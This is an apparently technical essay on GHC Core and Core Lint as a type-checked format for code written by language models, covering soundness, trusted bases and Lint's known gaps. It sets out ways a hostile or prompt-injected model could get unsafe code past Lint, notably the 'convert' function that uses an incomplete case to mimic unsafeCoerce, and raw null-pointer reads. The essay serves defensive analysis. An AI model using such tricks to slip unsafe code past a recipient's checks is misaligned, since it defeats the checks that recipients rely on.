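# GHC Core as a checkable output format for AI-generated code

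## What a type checker can promise about code written by a machine

A type checker is a program that reads another program without running it and rejects it if it uses a value of one type where another is required. Most compilers for typed languages apply one to the source code that people write. The Glasgow Haskell Compiler (GHC), the main compiler for the functional language Haskell, also has a second type checker, called Core Lint. GHC translates all Haskell code into Core, a small language in which every variable has an explicit type, and Core Lint can check the result. A language model could also output its code in Core or a similar language, and a checker would then accept or reject the code without a human reading it.

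A type checker is appealing because model-written code has many faults. *Unreliable in Practice?* (2026) analyses 86,726 compilation and runtime errors that seven models made in four programming languages, and finds that even the larger commercial models often made simple mistakes. In *Security of LLM-generated Code*, Morkonda, Selim and Assal (2026) imitated how developers use such models and found vulnerabilities in code from all seven models they tested. Most of these vulnerabilities were of critical or high severity.

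*Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) presents typed languages as a countermeasure to faulty code that can "look plausible, run immediately, and fail silently" in a dynamic language, where type errors surface only at run time. A typed language rejects code with type errors before it runs. The paper also cites a GitHub report that most compilation failures in model-written code are type-check errors. This is weaker support than it appears, because the figure covers only faults the compiler caught and doesn't show how many faults compile cleanly.

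### Types and ill-typed programs

A type describes a kind of value. Bool is the type of the two truth values, and Bool → Bool is the type of functions that take a truth value and return one. The standard setting for the theory is the lambda calculus, a tiny language made of functions. In it, λx:Bool. x is the function that takes a truth value x and returns it unchanged, and writing one term after another applies the first to the second. Here are three programs:

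```
(λx:Bool. x) true
true (λx:Bool. x)
if true then (λx:Bool. x) else false
```

The top line runs and gives true. The middle line tries to use true as a function. No rule of computation covers that, so execution cannot continue. UT Austin's course notes *Lecture 7* call such a program "stuck".

A checker can find the problem in advance by applying typing rules. Write t : T for "t has type T". The rule for application is then:

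```
if    t₁ : T₁ → T₂   and   t₂ : T₁
then  t₁ t₂ : T₂
```

The top program satisfies it, with Bool for both T₁ and T₂. The middle program is ill-typed because true can only have type Bool, which has no arrow, and no other rule covers applications.

The bottom program would run without trouble and return the function, but the checker rejects it because the rule for "if" requires both branches to have the same type. Better rules could accept more programs, but in a language that can express any computation, a type system that accepted exactly the programs that never get stuck would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. A checker that rejects every program that could get stuck must therefore reject some good ones too, and a model that writes for it will sometimes have to rewrite a program that had nothing wrong with it.

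### Type soundness

Type soundness is the theorem that a program accepted by the type checker cannot commit the errors the type system rules out. Robin Milner introduced it in 1978 with the slogan that well-typed programs cannot "go wrong". Timany, Krebbers and colleagues (2024), in *A Logical Approach to Type Soundness*, trace the proof now in common use to Wright and Felleisen in 1994 and to Robert Harper, who simplified it into two parts:

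- Progress: a well-typed program has either finished or can take another step.
- Preservation: if a well-typed program takes a step, the result is also well-typed.

Progress guarantees that a well-typed program either has finished or can take a step. Preservation guarantees that the program is still well-typed after that step, so progress applies again and the program never gets stuck.

The value of this guarantee depends on what the language's designers count as stuck. If their rule for following a pointer applies only to non-null pointers, then following a null pointer is a stuck state, and a sound type system excludes it. The theorem does not cover errors that the rules of computation allow.

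Timany and colleagues point to two further gaps. The theorem applies only to programs that are well-typed throughout, but most "safe" languages have escape hatches that let code bypass the type system, such as unsafePerformIO in Haskell or unsafe blocks in Rust. Progress and preservation also don't guarantee data abstraction, which lets a module keep its internal data private. They write that it is easy to prove soundness in this sense for a language whose abstraction mechanism is completely broken. Their alternative defines a type by how a term behaves, not by how it is written, which makes it possible to prove that a library is safe to use even though it contains unsafe code. Researchers have completed a machine-checked proof of this kind for a significant subset of Rust.

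### System F

In the calculus described so far, the identity function λx:Bool. x works only on truth values, so numbers need a separate identity function even though the code is the same. Jean-Yves Girard in 1972 and John Reynolds in 1974 independently removed this duplication with System F, in which functions can take types as well as values as arguments.

UT Austin's *Lecture 8* builds System F by adding two constructs. A type abstraction, written Λα. t, is a term with a blank, α, where a type will go. A type application, written t T, fills the blank with the type T. The identity function in full, and what happens on applying it to true, are:

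```
id = Λα. λx:α. x                       id : ∀α. α → α
id Bool       →  λx:Bool. x            id Bool : Bool → Bool
id Bool true  →  (λx:Bool. x) true  →  true
```

The symbol ∀α means "for every type α". Each construct has one typing rule. If t has type T while α stands for an unknown type, then Λα. t has type ∀α. T. If t has type ∀α. T, then t U has type T with α replaced by U.

Erasing all the types from a program doesn't change how it runs, but the types sometimes give a surprising amount of information about its behaviour. In System F, every function of type ∀α. α → α must be the identity, because code that has to work for all types can do nothing with its argument except return it. This property, called parametricity, fails in languages that let a program inspect types at run time. Every well-typed System F program also terminates, but general-purpose languages lose this guarantee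 by adding features such as unrestricted recursion.

### Who supplies the types

A question is decidable if some algorithm always halts with the right answer. Type checking is decidable for fully annotated System F because the term contains enough type information (Geuvers, 2026, *Lecture 2*). The typing rules serve as the algorithm. In the simpler calculus, to check that an application M N has type A, the checker works out the type B of N and then checks that M has type B → A.

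Without the annotations, no algorithm can decide whether a System F term has any type, or whether it has a particular type, as Wells (1999) proved in *Typability and type checking in System F are equivalent and undecidable*. Wells showed that an algorithm for checking a particular type would also solve semi-unification, a matching problem already known to be undecidable, and then encoded that checking problem in the question of whether a term has any type. Wells also mentions a result by Schubert that the problem remains undecidable when only the variables have type annotations.

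Wells concluded that no functional language would adopt all of System F with fully automatic type inference. Haskell and OCaml restrict the language to make inference possible again. *Lecture 20* (Cecchetti, 2025) describes a restricted version in which "for every type" may appear only at the outermost level of a type, and only a let definition can introduce it.

The author of code in a delivery format can either write out every type, which keeps the checker simple, or write in a restricted language and leave the types to elaboration, which translates source code with implicit types into code that states them all. Writing out every type can make the code much larger. Appel, Michael and colleagues (2003), in *A Trustworthy Proof Checker*, faced the same trade-off with machine-checkable proofs. A fully explicit proof could be exponentially larger than one that left out the inferable parts,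 but the algorithm for restoring those parts was too complex to trust. They kept the proofs explicit and stored repeated pieces only once.

### Intermediate languages and the trusted base

Compilers usually reach machine code through one or more intermediate languages, each closer to the hardware than the one before. As *Foundational Proof-Carrying Code* (Appel, 2001) describes, conventional compilers check the source program and then throw the types away, since the later stages can translate the program without them. A type-preserving compiler keeps the types and can check the program again at each level. The type systems get more complicated at lower levels, but a program that type-checks at a low level is safe even if the earlier stages of the compiler have bugs.

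A language model could replace the earlier compiler stages, because the check concerns only the code that arrives. Necula's *Proof-Carrying Code* applies the same idea to programs from untrusted sources. The host publishes a safety policy, the producer sends machine code with a proof that the code obeys it, and the host validates the proof before running anything. Tampering with the code or the proof usually makes validation fail, and if the altered package still validates, the altered code is also safe.

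The guarantee then depends on the trusted base, which is everything that must be correct for the guarantee to hold, such as the checker, the code generator, the runtime system and any trusted libraries. This is close to the security term "trusted computing base", though NIST's *trusted computing base (TCB)* entry includes hardware and firmware as well as software. The size of the trusted base matters because any line of it could contain a bug. Appel and colleagues put the trusted code of several Java virtual machines at 50,000 to 200,000 lines and got their own system below 2,700. They also cite a count of roughly one security-relevant bug per 3,000 lines in the first Java-enabled browsers. If that rate carried over, which is a crude assumption, the trusted code of the largest virtual machine would contain more than 60 such bugs and theirs about one.

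Most of the lines that Appel and colleagues count as trusted, 1,865 of them, define what "safe" means on one model of processor and do no checking. They count these lines as trusted because an accurate checker is useless if it checks the wrong theorem.

### Three guarantees

Someone who asks for "safe" code may want any of three things. The most basic is type and memory safety, which means the program never uses a number as a function and never reads or writes memory outside its own data. Soundness theorems are about this kind of safety.

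Confinement is the guarantee that code can read or affect only what it has been given access to. Type safety does not provide it, since a well-typed program can still delete a user's files through the ordinary library function. But confinement often depends on type safety. In their paper on *TALx86*, a typed version of Intel assembly language, Morrisett, Crary and colleagues observe that Java's security model relies on the type system to stop untrusted code from bypassing the run-time checks that enforce the policy. Appel shows how to build part of a policy into the definition of safety itself, by requiring that the machine's load instruction use only addresses the program may read. A forbidden read then becomes a stuck state, so a proof that the program never gets stuck rules it out. Other policies depend on a host keeping a permission or a secret in private data. For these policies, the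 gap that Timany and colleagues identify between soundness and working data abstraction becomes a security problem.

Functional correctness means that a program does what its specification says. Type safety falls far short of this, as an example from Morrisett and colleagues shows. Their assembly routine adds the numbers from 1 to n, and its next-to-last instruction copies the total into the register from which the caller reads the result. Without that instruction, the routine still type-checks, because the register already holds an integer, the used-up loop counter.

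A machine needs a formal statement of what the user wanted before it can check that code is correct, and somebody has to confirm that statement. *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts* (2025) describes an attempt at this for Ansible, a language for configuring computers. The user approves a formal query that reads much like English, and a tool named Astrogator checks the generated code against it. On 21 tasks, it verified correct code in 83% of cases and identified incorrect code in 92%. These results are respectable for a narrow language, but they fall short of a guarantee that would let a user skip reviewing the code.

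### Two kinds of author, and four tests

The value of a check also depends on who wrote the code. If the author only makes mistakes, a checker that catches most faults is still useful, because the author will seldom write the very odd program needed to get through a hole in it. A hostile author looks for such a hole and needs only one. A model can act as a hostile author without being trained to, for example when instructions planted in a web page or a code comment manipulate it. Necula designed for hostile authors. He argued that a digital signature can establish where code came from, but that even trusted people, and the compilers they write, sometimes make errors or act maliciously.

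Appel and colleagues show a possible attack on their logical framework, in which one line declares an axiom that counts as a proof of any formula. An author who could add that line could "prove" any program safe, and every step would pass the checker. The recipient therefore has to fix the axioms and the theorem, and the author may supply only the proof. Likewise, the recipient of code must decide what type the program should have, which libraries it may import and which language features it may use. Otherwise the author can make an unsafe program type-check with an escape hatch such as Haskell's unsafeCoerce, which passes off a value of one type as a value of another.

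These distinctions give four tests for any format in which a model might deliver code:

1. Can a machine check it cheaply? Decidability is the minimum. The check must also be fast on programs of realistic size, and its trusted base small enough to examine. Theory alone does not settle speed: Cecchetti notes that checking under the Haskell and OCaml restrictions can take exponential time in principle, yet causes no problem in practice.
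2. Can a model write it? Explicit types move work from the checker to the author. The evidence to look for is how often a model's output passes, and how many attempts that takes.
3. Does acceptance imply something worth having? That means naming which of the three guarantees follows, and asking whether it covers the faults that model-written code actually has.
4. Does that guarantee survive a hostile author? A pass rate measured on ordinary mistakes is no evidence here. What counts is whether the recipient has closed the escape hatches, and whether the trusted base holds up against someone who is trying to break it.

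## How GHC rejects ill-typed programs and checks its own Core

GHC's main type checker works on Haskell source, where programmers leave most types implicit, and rejects a program if no types fit. Core Lint checks only the resulting Core. A model that delivered Core would bypass the main checker, so the recipient would depend on Core Lint alone.

### From source to Core

GHC takes a program through seven stages:

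1. Parsing: GHC turns the text into a syntax tree.
2. Renaming: GHC finds the definition that each name refers to, and rejects names that have none.
3. Constraint generation and solving: GHC collects the conditions that the types must meet, then looks for types that meet them.
4. Elaboration: GHC writes the types it found into the tree.
5. Desugaring: GHC translates the tree into Core.
6. Optimisation: GHC rewrites the Core many times to make the program faster.
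7. Code generation: GHC translates the Core through two lower-level languages, STG and C--, into machine code.

Desugaring translates Haskell into Core, a much smaller language. In his talk *Into the Core*, GHC co-creator Simon Peyton Jones (2016) counted more than 100 kinds of syntax node in Haskell and 15 in Core.

GHC finds type errors when it solves the constraints. Take this function, in which words splits a string into a list of words and not reverses a truth value:

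```
bad s = not (words s)
```

The programmer has not given a type for s, so GHC calls it α and works through the body. Writing ~ for "is the same type as", it collects two constraints:

```
α ~ String          words takes a String, and its argument is s
[String] ~ Bool     not takes a Bool, and its argument is a list of strings
```

GHC solves α ~ String by setting α to String. It can't solve [String] ~ Bool, because both types are already known and differ. GHC reports the mismatch and stops before it produces any Core.

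### Elaborating two functions

The following functions are both well-typed:

```
pair :: a -> (a, a)
pair x = (x, x)

double :: Num a => a -> a
double x = x + x
```

The condition Num a in the type of double means that a must be a type with arithmetic. In Core, with the sign @ marking each type argument, the functions become:

```
pair   : ∀a. a → (a, a)
pair   = Λa. λ(x:a). (,) @a @a x x

double : ∀a. Num a → a → a
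double = Λa. λ(d:Num a). λ(x:a). (+) @a d x x
```

In `pair`, the function `(,)` builds a pair. Its type is `∀b. ∀c. b → c → (b, c)`, so it takes two type arguments before the two values. Elaboration supplies the type `a` for both type arguments.

In double, GHC has turned the constraint Num a into an ordinary argument, d. This argument is a class dictionary, a record of the addition, multiplication and other arithmetic functions for one type. The term (+) @a d selects the addition function from it. Each caller has to pass the right dictionary, so double 5 on machine integers becomes double @Int $fNumInt 5, where $fNumInt is GHC's name for the Int dictionary. GHC solves the constraint Num Int by finding that dictionary. It rejects double True because the standard library has no dictionary for Num Bool.

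Peyton Jones shows GHC's output for a function that adds 1 to an Int. Without optimisation, it has the form above, with the plus function applied to the type Int, the dictionary $fNumInt and two numbers. With optimisation, the dictionary is gone, and the Core unpacks the integer and calls the primitive machine addition directly. Core therefore stays close to the source when it leaves the desugarer, but can look very different after optimisation.

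### Coercions and casts

Type arguments and dictionaries need only System F, as *Bidirectional Type Class Instances (Extended Version)* (2019) points out. Other Haskell features need more. One of them is the newtype, which gives an existing type a new name that the type checker treats as different:

```
newtype Age = MkAge Int

birthday :: Age -> Age
birthday (MkAge n) = MkAge (n + 1)
```

An Age and an Int have the same representation in memory, but a programmer cannot pass one to a function that takes the other. The constructor MkAge should do no work at run time, since there is nothing to convert. System F cannot express a change of type that does no work.

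System FC adds one. A coercion γ : T₁ ~ T₂ is evidence that two types are equal or share a representation, and the cast e ▷ γ uses it to turn a term of type T₁ into one of type T₂. From the newtype declaration, GHC generates an axiom, which it calls something like ageInt, with the type Age ~ Int. The function then becomes:

```
birthday = λ(a:Age). ((+) @Int $fNumInt (a ▷ ageInt) 1) ▷ sym ageInt
```

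The inner cast turns the age into an Int so that it can be added. The outer cast turns the sum back into an Age using sym ageInt, which is ageInt reversed and has type Int ~ Age. GHC erases both casts before the program runs. *SymFC* (2026) describes such coercions as the basis of several of Haskell's advanced type features.

Core has a fixed set of ways to build coercions. Any type is equal to itself, coercions can be reversed or chained, and a coercion between two types gives one between larger types that contain them, such as Maybe Age ~ Maybe Int. No combination of these gives Char ~ Bool unless some axiom implies it. GHC generates the axioms from declarations in the program, and a recipient of Core must not let its author add more. An author who could declare Char ~ Bool could cast any character to a truth value, just as an extra axiom would have defeated the proof checker of Appel and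 colleagues.

Code can also receive a coercion at run time by matching on a data constructor that carries one. Peyton Jones gives the example of a type T a with a constructor T1 that exists only when a is Bool. Matching on T1 brings a coercion c : a ~ Bool into scope, so the code in that branch can use a value y of type a as a Bool by writing y ▷ c. If an optimisation moves the expression not (y ▷ c) out of the branch, to a place where a might be some other type, c is no longer in scope and Lint rejects the result. If Core left the coercion implicit, the moved code would refer only to y and would look correct.

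### Core's grammar and typing rules

The grammar of Core expressions, slightly simplified, is:

```
e ::= x                           variable
    | literal                     a number, character or string
    | λ(x:T). e                   abstraction over a value
    | Λa. e                       abstraction over a type
    | e₁ e₂                       application to a value
    | e @T                        application to a type
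    | let x:T = e₁ in e₂          local definition
    | case e of { alternatives }  choice by constructor or literal
    | e ▷ γ                       cast
```

GHC stores all of this with nine constructors, because it uses one constructor for both kinds of abstraction and another for both kinds of application. It represents types and coercions as expressions so that they can be arguments. *Embracing a mechanized formalization gap* (2019) lists a tenth constructor, Tick, which only marks profiling information.

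The main typing rules are:

```
Variable          if the definition or binder of x gives it type T
                  then  x : T

Abstraction       if    e : T₂, assuming x : T₁
                  then  λ(x:T₁). e : T₁ → T₂

Type abstraction  if    e : T, with a standing for an unknown type
                  then  Λa. e : ∀a. T

Application       if    e₁ : T₁ → T₂  and  e₂ : T₁
                  then  e₁ e₂ : T₂

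Type application  if    e : ∀a. T
                  then  e @U : T with a replaced by U

Cast              if    e : T₁  and  γ : T₁ ~ T₂
                  then  e ▷ γ : T₂
```

In a type application, U must also have the same kind as a. A kind is the type of a type. Int has kind Type, while Maybe has kind Type → Type because it needs a type argument before it describes any values.

Each form of expression has exactly one rule, so Lint never has to search or guess. Peyton Jones calls this kind of checking fast and easy, and type inference for Haskell complex and slow.

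GHC also has a function, exprType, that reads the type off an expression without checking it. According to GHC's source, exprType finds the type of a cast by taking the right-hand side of the coercion, without looking at the expression inside. The optimiser can use exprType on Core that is already well-typed, but code from an untrusted author needs Lint's full check because it may not be well-typed.

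Lint also enforces conventions unrelated to type soundness, which anyone writing Core by hand must follow too. For example, the default alternative of a case expression must come first, and the other alternatives must follow in a fixed order.

### Checking pair, then breaking it

To check pair, Lint enters the two abstractions, records that a is a type and that x has type a, and then works outwards from the innermost function:

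```
(,)                         : ∀b. ∀c. b → c → (b, c)
(,) @a                      : ∀c. a → c → (a, c)
(,) @a @a                   : a → a → (a, a)
(,) @a @a x                 : a → (a, a)
(,) @a @a x x               : (a, a)
λ(x:a). (,) @a @a x x       : a → (a, a)
Λa. λ(x:a). (,) @a @a x x   : ∀a. a → (a, a)
```

The last type matches the declared type of pair, so Lint accepts the definition.

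Now change the second type argument from a to Int:

```
(,) @a @Int                 : a → Int → (a, Int)
(,) @a @Int x               : Int → (a, Int)
(,) @a @Int x x             rejected
```

The type application is legal because Int is a valid type. Lint also accepts the first x. The error appears at the second x, where the function now requires an Int but x has type a. Lint's message gives the expected type (Int), the actual type (a) and the argument (x). GHC then prints the whole program and exits.

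GHC erases types before it generates machine code, so the broken version of pair would have run exactly like the good one. But if Lint accepted the false result type (a, Int), a caller could pass in a string and then add 1 to the second half of the pair. An author who writes Core directly therefore has to get every annotation right, even where a mistake would not change what the function does.

### The Core Lint guarantee

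A comment in GHC's source code for Core Lint gives the guarantee. The compiled program will not have a segmentation fault, which is a crash caused by touching memory the program may not use, provided that:

- Core Lint passes;
- the program contains no unsafe coercions;
- all coercions supplied by plugins are valid;
- all case matches are complete;
- there are no bugs downstream, for example in the code generator.

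The comment adds that this makes it possible to "decouple the safety of the resulting program from the type inference algorithm". This property would let a language model replace GHC's front end. The same guarantee appears in the source of GHC 9.15, a development version.

It is a guarantee of type and memory safety only, not of confinement or functional correctness.

Core Lint's guarantee covers only the Core it has checked. If Lint checks the delivered code once and GHC then optimises it, the optimiser becomes part of the trusted base. To avoid that, the recipient has to run Lint again after each optimisation pass.

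Lint is part of the trusted base, and it is hard to separate from the compiler because its module imports more than 50 other GHC modules. GHC's developers maintain a formal definition of System FC alongside the code, but they have to update it by hand whenever they change Lint.

Some of Lint's rules exist because of subtle bugs. For example, Lint now rejects jumps to join points from inside casts. Join points are local blocks of code that a program jumps to instead of calling like ordinary functions. In bug #21716, an optimisation that moved code into a join point reached from inside a cast could pass an Age to a function that expected an Int. The problem is easy to miss because casts disappear before the program runs.

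**No unsafe coercions.** GHC's library contains a primitive, unsafeEqualityProof, that supplies evidence that any two types are equal. The function unsafeCoerce is built on it. Lint checks for some of the crudest misuses, such as converting between values of different sizes, but it cannot tell in general whether an unsafe coercion is justified. A recipient can search delivered code for the primitive, but the search has to cover imported functions too, because a library function may use it internally and let callers make the same unsafe coercions.

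**Valid plugin coercions.** A type-checker plugin is third-party code that runs inside GHC and can add new facts about types, such as the laws of arithmetic on type-level numbers. It can also give GHC a coercion that asserts two types are equal without a proof that Lint could inspect. The recipient can avoid this problem by forbidding plugins and any coercions that came from them.

Incomplete case matches are the most serious gap, because Lint does not check for them and whoever writes the code controls whether the matches are complete.

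### Why Lint does not check for missing cases

A case expression is complete if it has an alternative for every value that can reach it. It does not have to mention every constructor. Suppose a Light is Red, Amber or Green:

```
case light of
  Red → stop
  _   → case light of { Amber → slow; Green → go }
```

The inner case needs no alternative for Red, because the outer one has already dealt with it. The optimiser uses this reasoning to delete alternatives that can never run. It may then move the inner case elsewhere:

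```
let t = case light of { Amber → slow; Green → go }
in  case light of { Red → stop; _ → t }
```

This is still correct because Haskell is lazy. The program evaluates t only if it needs the value, which it never does when the light is red. But a checker can't tell from the definition of t alone why the case has no branch for Red. GHC's developers give an example of this kind to explain why Lint does not complain about incomplete cases.

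The types can also rule out constructors, as with T1, which exists only when a is Bool. GHC's main type checker may need long chains of reasoning to rule one out, and Lint would have to repeat them. GHC's developers tried two checks on case expressions with no alternatives. One rejected a correct program after the optimiser had inlined a function, as GHC's *Core Lint error on empty case* records, and the developers gave up both.

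When a needed alternative is missing, the program can crash. *Lint should check for inexhaustive alternatives*, a GHC improvement request, describes bug #11172, in which the optimiser deleted an alternative that it should have kept. Only the alternative for the constructor Left remained, so GHC generated code that did not test which constructor a value had. The program then read a value built with Right as a Left, and soon crashed with a segmentation fault. Lint had no check that could have caught the mistake.

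The developers treat this as a problem of compiler bugs, because GHC's own front end does not produce an incomplete case without a reason. A hostile author can write one on purpose:

```
convert : ∀a. ∀b. a → b
convert = Λa. Λb. λ(x:a). case Right @b @a x of { Left (y:b) → y }
```

A value of type Either b a is either a Left containing a b or a Right containing an a. This function builds a Right and then handles only Left. Every step obeys the typing rules, yet the function appears to convert a value of any type to any other type. So an author who can submit arbitrary Core has something close to unsafeCoerce without using any unsafe coercion.

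The request for improvement proposes a partial fix in which Lint would track which constructors each variable can no longer be and apply a simple test based on types. Its author guesses that the test would succeed 99.5% of the time in cases that depend on type reasoning. A recipient of delivered code could instead apply a cruder rule that every case must list all the constructors or include a default. That rule would reject some correct programs, but it is easy to check and closes the gap.

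A related hole involves values that the optimiser believes a program will never use. GHC sometimes replaces such a value with a "rubbish" filler of the right type. If the optimiser is wrong and the program uses the filler, the program can crash with a segmentation fault, as in bug #26416. According to a comment in GHC's source, Lint only warns about these fillers, and only at a late stage, because their presence is not necessarily an error. A recipient would want to reject them outright.

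### Primitives and foreign calls

The guarantee also needs a condition that the comment in GHC's source does not state. Core programs can call primitive operations on raw memory, and some of these are unsafe even when their arguments have the right types. This expression reads an integer from address zero:

```
indexIntOffAddr# nullAddr# 0#
```

The operation receives the address and integer offset it requires, so Lint accepts the expression. The program will normally crash, even though it contains no unsafe coercion or case expression.

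Arrays have the same problem. According to the *Debugging the compiler* chapter of GHC's user manual, the programmer must check that the position passed to operations such as `writeArray#` lies inside the array. A well-typed call with too large a position writes over other memory. The option `-fcheck-prim-bounds` adds a check that stops the program if the position is out of bounds, but the manual describes it as a debugging measure and warns against relying on it as the main defence.

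Foreign calls are calls to code in another language, usually C. The Haskell programmer declares a type for the C function, and GHC accepts the declaration because it cannot inspect the C code. If the declared type is wrong, or the C function writes outside its own data, Lint cannot detect the error.

The type system allows some uses of these operations that the real machine cannot carry out safely, so type soundness does not hold for them. Ordinary Haskell programs mostly avoid this problem because they call the primitives through library functions that check positions first. A recipient of Core has to enforce similar protection by letting delivered code call only functions on an approved list, and has to add the libraries behind those functions to the trusted base. Safe Haskell, GHC's mode for untrusted code, addresses the source-level version of this problem.

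### Lint is off by default

GHC runs Core Lint after a pass only when the user turns on the option -dcore-lint, and the code for GHC 9.15 has the same condition. The manual lists the option under compiler debugging and describes it as a check on GHC, not on the user's code. A broader option, -dlint, also turns on checks for GHC's lower-level intermediate languages and makes GHC add a default branch, which raises an error, to the incomplete case expressions it generates.

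GHC's developers routinely use Lint. *Lint performance*, a message from Ben to a GHC mailing list, notes that the compiler's test suite turns it on by default. The slowdown is noticeable but modest. GHC's *Make Core Lint faster* reports that a full build and test of the compiler ran 25% faster without Lint. That figure includes checks after many passes on a very large program. Checking a delivered program once should take much less time, so Core does well on the criterion that checking be quick.

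Some users have asked for Lint as a security measure. GHC's *SafeHaskell implying other options* says that several bugs in the main type checker amounted to an unsafeCoerce, and that Lint often caught them. It proposes turning Lint on by default, at least for Safe Haskell. The manual still presents Lint as an option.

Core Lint does not check everything that Haskell's types can express. Linear types, for example, can require a function to use its argument exactly once. GHC has a separate option for checking this in Core, because some optimisations break the property and valid programs can fail the check. A recipient who wants linear types to ensure that code closes every file it opens cannot rely on ordinary Core Lint.

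### Why GHC keeps a typed Core

Peyton Jones gives three reasons for keeping types in the intermediate language. A small language makes the optimiser and code generator simpler. Lint tests most of the compiler, since the desugarer must produce well-typed Core and every optimisation must keep it well-typed. Designers can also use Core to test new ideas for Haskell's type system, because a proposed feature must be sound if it translates into Core, and they should reconsider any that doesn't.

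The last argument depends on Core being much better defined than Haskell. Peyton Jones jokes that GHC's version of Haskell is ill-defined and that almost nobody completely understands it. *Constrained Type Families* (2017) says its authors knew of no precise semantics for the source language that covered all of GHC's modern features.

System F could not support the features that Haskell's designers wanted, so Sulzmann and colleagues introduced System FC in 2007. *Understanding Haskell-style Overloading via Open Data and Open Functions* (2025) explains that System FC initially combined System F with explicit proofs of type equality, which GHC used to implement associated types and data types like T.

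Core Lint still exposes bugs in GHC. A Lint error revealed that the main type checker had put a coercion in the wrong place, a bug that GHC's developers fixed in November 2025. This is good evidence that Lint catches accidental faults in machine-produced Core. It is weaker evidence that Lint would catch hostile code, because compiler bugs are not designed to evade the checker.

### Newtype deriving and roles

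Lint only enforces the rules of Core, so it cannot catch errors that unsound rules allow. This happened with newtype deriving, a feature that lets a newtype reuse the class functions of its underlying type. To derive Num for Age, a newtype over Int, GHC casts the arithmetic dictionary for Int to a dictionary for Age. This is safe for arithmetic because addition runs the same code on the same representation for both types.

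The trouble came from combining this with type families, which are functions from types to types. A type family can give unrelated answers for Int and Age:

```
type family Stored a
type instance Stored Int = Int
type instance Stored Age = Bool

class Store a where
  store :: a -> Stored a

instance Store Int where
  store n = n + 1
```

For Int, the function store has type Int → Int. For Age, it should have type Age → Bool. When a programmer derived Store for Age, GHC reused the Int version and needed a coercion from one type to the other. Core's rules supplied it in three steps:

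```
sym ageInt           : Int ~ Age
Stored (sym ageInt)  : Stored Int ~ Stored Age
which means          : Int ~ Bool
```

The program could then treat an integer as a truth value, with no unsafeCoerce in the source. Lint accepted the Core because each coercion followed the rules.

The cause was that Core used one kind of equality for two different facts. Int and Age have the same representation in memory, but they are not the same type, and a type family can tell them apart. GHC 7.8, released in 2014, repaired this by separating two equalities:

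- Nominal equality means that two types are the same type. Int and Age are not nominally equal.
- Representational equality means that values of the two types look the same in memory. Int and Age are representationally equal.

A newtype's axiom now proves only representational equality, and a coercion may pass through a type family only if it proves nominal equality. The second line of the derivation above is therefore invalid, so the derivation no longer produces the coercion Int ~ Bool.

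GHC also gives each parameter of a type constructor a role, which specifies the kind of equality sufficient to convert the larger type. The parameter of a list has a representational role, so a program can convert a list of ages to a list of integers without doing any work at runtime. The parameter of Store needs a nominal role because Stored depends on it, and GHC now refuses to derive the instance.

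Lint enforces the new distinction by requiring the coercion in a cast to have a representational role, and it reports a "role incompatibility" otherwise. The shorthand ~ in the typing rules above does not show the role.

The repair changed the language that Lint checks. *Understanding Haskell-style Overloading via Open Data and Open Functions* notes that new Haskell features can require further extensions to System FC, and then a new proof of type safety. Because Core's rules have to change with Haskell, a recipient who adopted Core as a delivery format would need to commit to a particular version and trust that it is sound.

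## Should a model write Core directly or write Haskell?

Core Lint checks Core regardless of where it came from. A model could therefore write Core directly, with every type spelled out, or write Haskell and leave elaboration to GHC's front end, the stages from parsing to desugaring. Writing Core directly faces an obstacle regardless of the model's skill, because GHC can no longer read Core from a text format, as it could for a few versions.

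### External Core

GHC 5.02 introduced External Core, a text format for passing Core to other programs, such as optimisers and code generators written outside GHC. GHC could already print Core for people debugging the compiler, but that output had no fixed grammar. Tolmach and Chevalier (2011), in *An External Representation for the GHC Core Language*, give External Core a complete one. In their notation, a function that applies another function twice looks like this:

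```
main:Example.twice :: %forall a . (a -> a) -> a -> a =
  \ @ a (f :: a -> a) (x :: a) -> f (f x);
```

The writer has to state every type abstraction and application, even those a program could work out. This makes the files considerably longer, but a checker can then handle any self-contained piece of Core without reconstructing types. GHC's source code came with a stand-alone type checker and an interpreter for the format, so a recipient could check a program without Lint and the many GHC modules it depends on.

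External Core was meant to connect compiler tools, not to keep out hostile code. Its grammar includes %unsafe, a coercion between any two types, and a construct for calling C functions. It also lets a case expression omit alternatives, on the assumption that GHC has shown they cannot occur. A recipient of External Core would have had to ban or restrict all of these, as a recipient of Core would today.

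GHC could write External Core files before it could read them. *Generating External Core Files*, from the GHC 5.02.1 manual, describes only output. By version 6.2, GHC could accept an External Core file in place of a Haskell one, according to its *Generating and compiling External Core Files*.

GHC soon lost the ability to read External Core files. In October 2006, *GHC Core still supported?* (Apple, 2006) reported that a development snapshot of GHC failed to parse the External Core file it had written for a module containing one data type with one constructor. Peyton Jones replied that the feature was "lonely and unloved" and tended to fall behind when the rest of the compiler changed. The GHC 6.6 manual still documented the ability to compile these files.

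GHC's *Release notes for version 6.10.1* announce that External Core works again, but only for output. The manual for GHC 7.8.2 confirms that the compiler could not read External Core files as source. Tolmach and Chevalier explain that they put off support for input because GHC follows many undocumented conventions when it produces Core, so an outside tool would struggle to write Core compatible with that of GHC's own libraries. A language model would have the same difficulty, since almost any useful program calls the standard library.

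*Removing -fext-core* (Seipp, April 2014) proposed dropping External Core because it had been broken for some time, nobody seemed to use or maintain it, and plugins gave better access to Core. Richard Eisenberg, another GHC developer, supported the proposal and said he had caused much of the breakage by changing Core without updating the external format. He also pointed out that GHC still contained an External Core parser that the rest of the compiler never called. Peyton Jones was sorry to lose the feature, because a text file is the simplest way to connect GHC to systems written in other languages, but he had repeatedly looked for a maintainer and found none.

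*Remove external core* (Seipp, 2014) reached GHC's main branch on 3 May 2014 and deleted 3,733 lines, including the unused parser. In a comment closing the related bug report, *External Core needs love*, thoughtpolice gave years without maintenance as the reason. The bug report's target release was 7.10.1, but the removal does not appear in GHC's *Release notes for version 7.10.1*.

External Core failed for lack of users and maintainers. AI systems that wrote code in it would be users, but someone would still have to update the format whenever Core changed and solve the library problem that Tolmach and Chevalier put off.

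### Building Core through the GHC API

The remaining way to get Core generated outside GHC into the compiler is to write a Haskell program that builds it. The program can use GHC as a library, through the GHC API, or it can be a plugin, a module that GHC loads during compilation to change the Core between passes.

In *Dive into GHC*, Diehl uses the API to build a module containing only the identity function. Each variable needs a name with a unique number, a type, and a record of ten facts for the optimiser, such as whether the function always uses its argument. The program joins the variables into an expression and puts it into a module record with 27 fields, most of them set to empty defaults. It then calls the later compiler stages one at a time to produce assembly code.

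Even this small example contains a type error:

```
correct         f = Λa. λ(x:a). x        f : ∀a. a → a
as Diehl has it  f = λ(x:a). x            f : a → a
```

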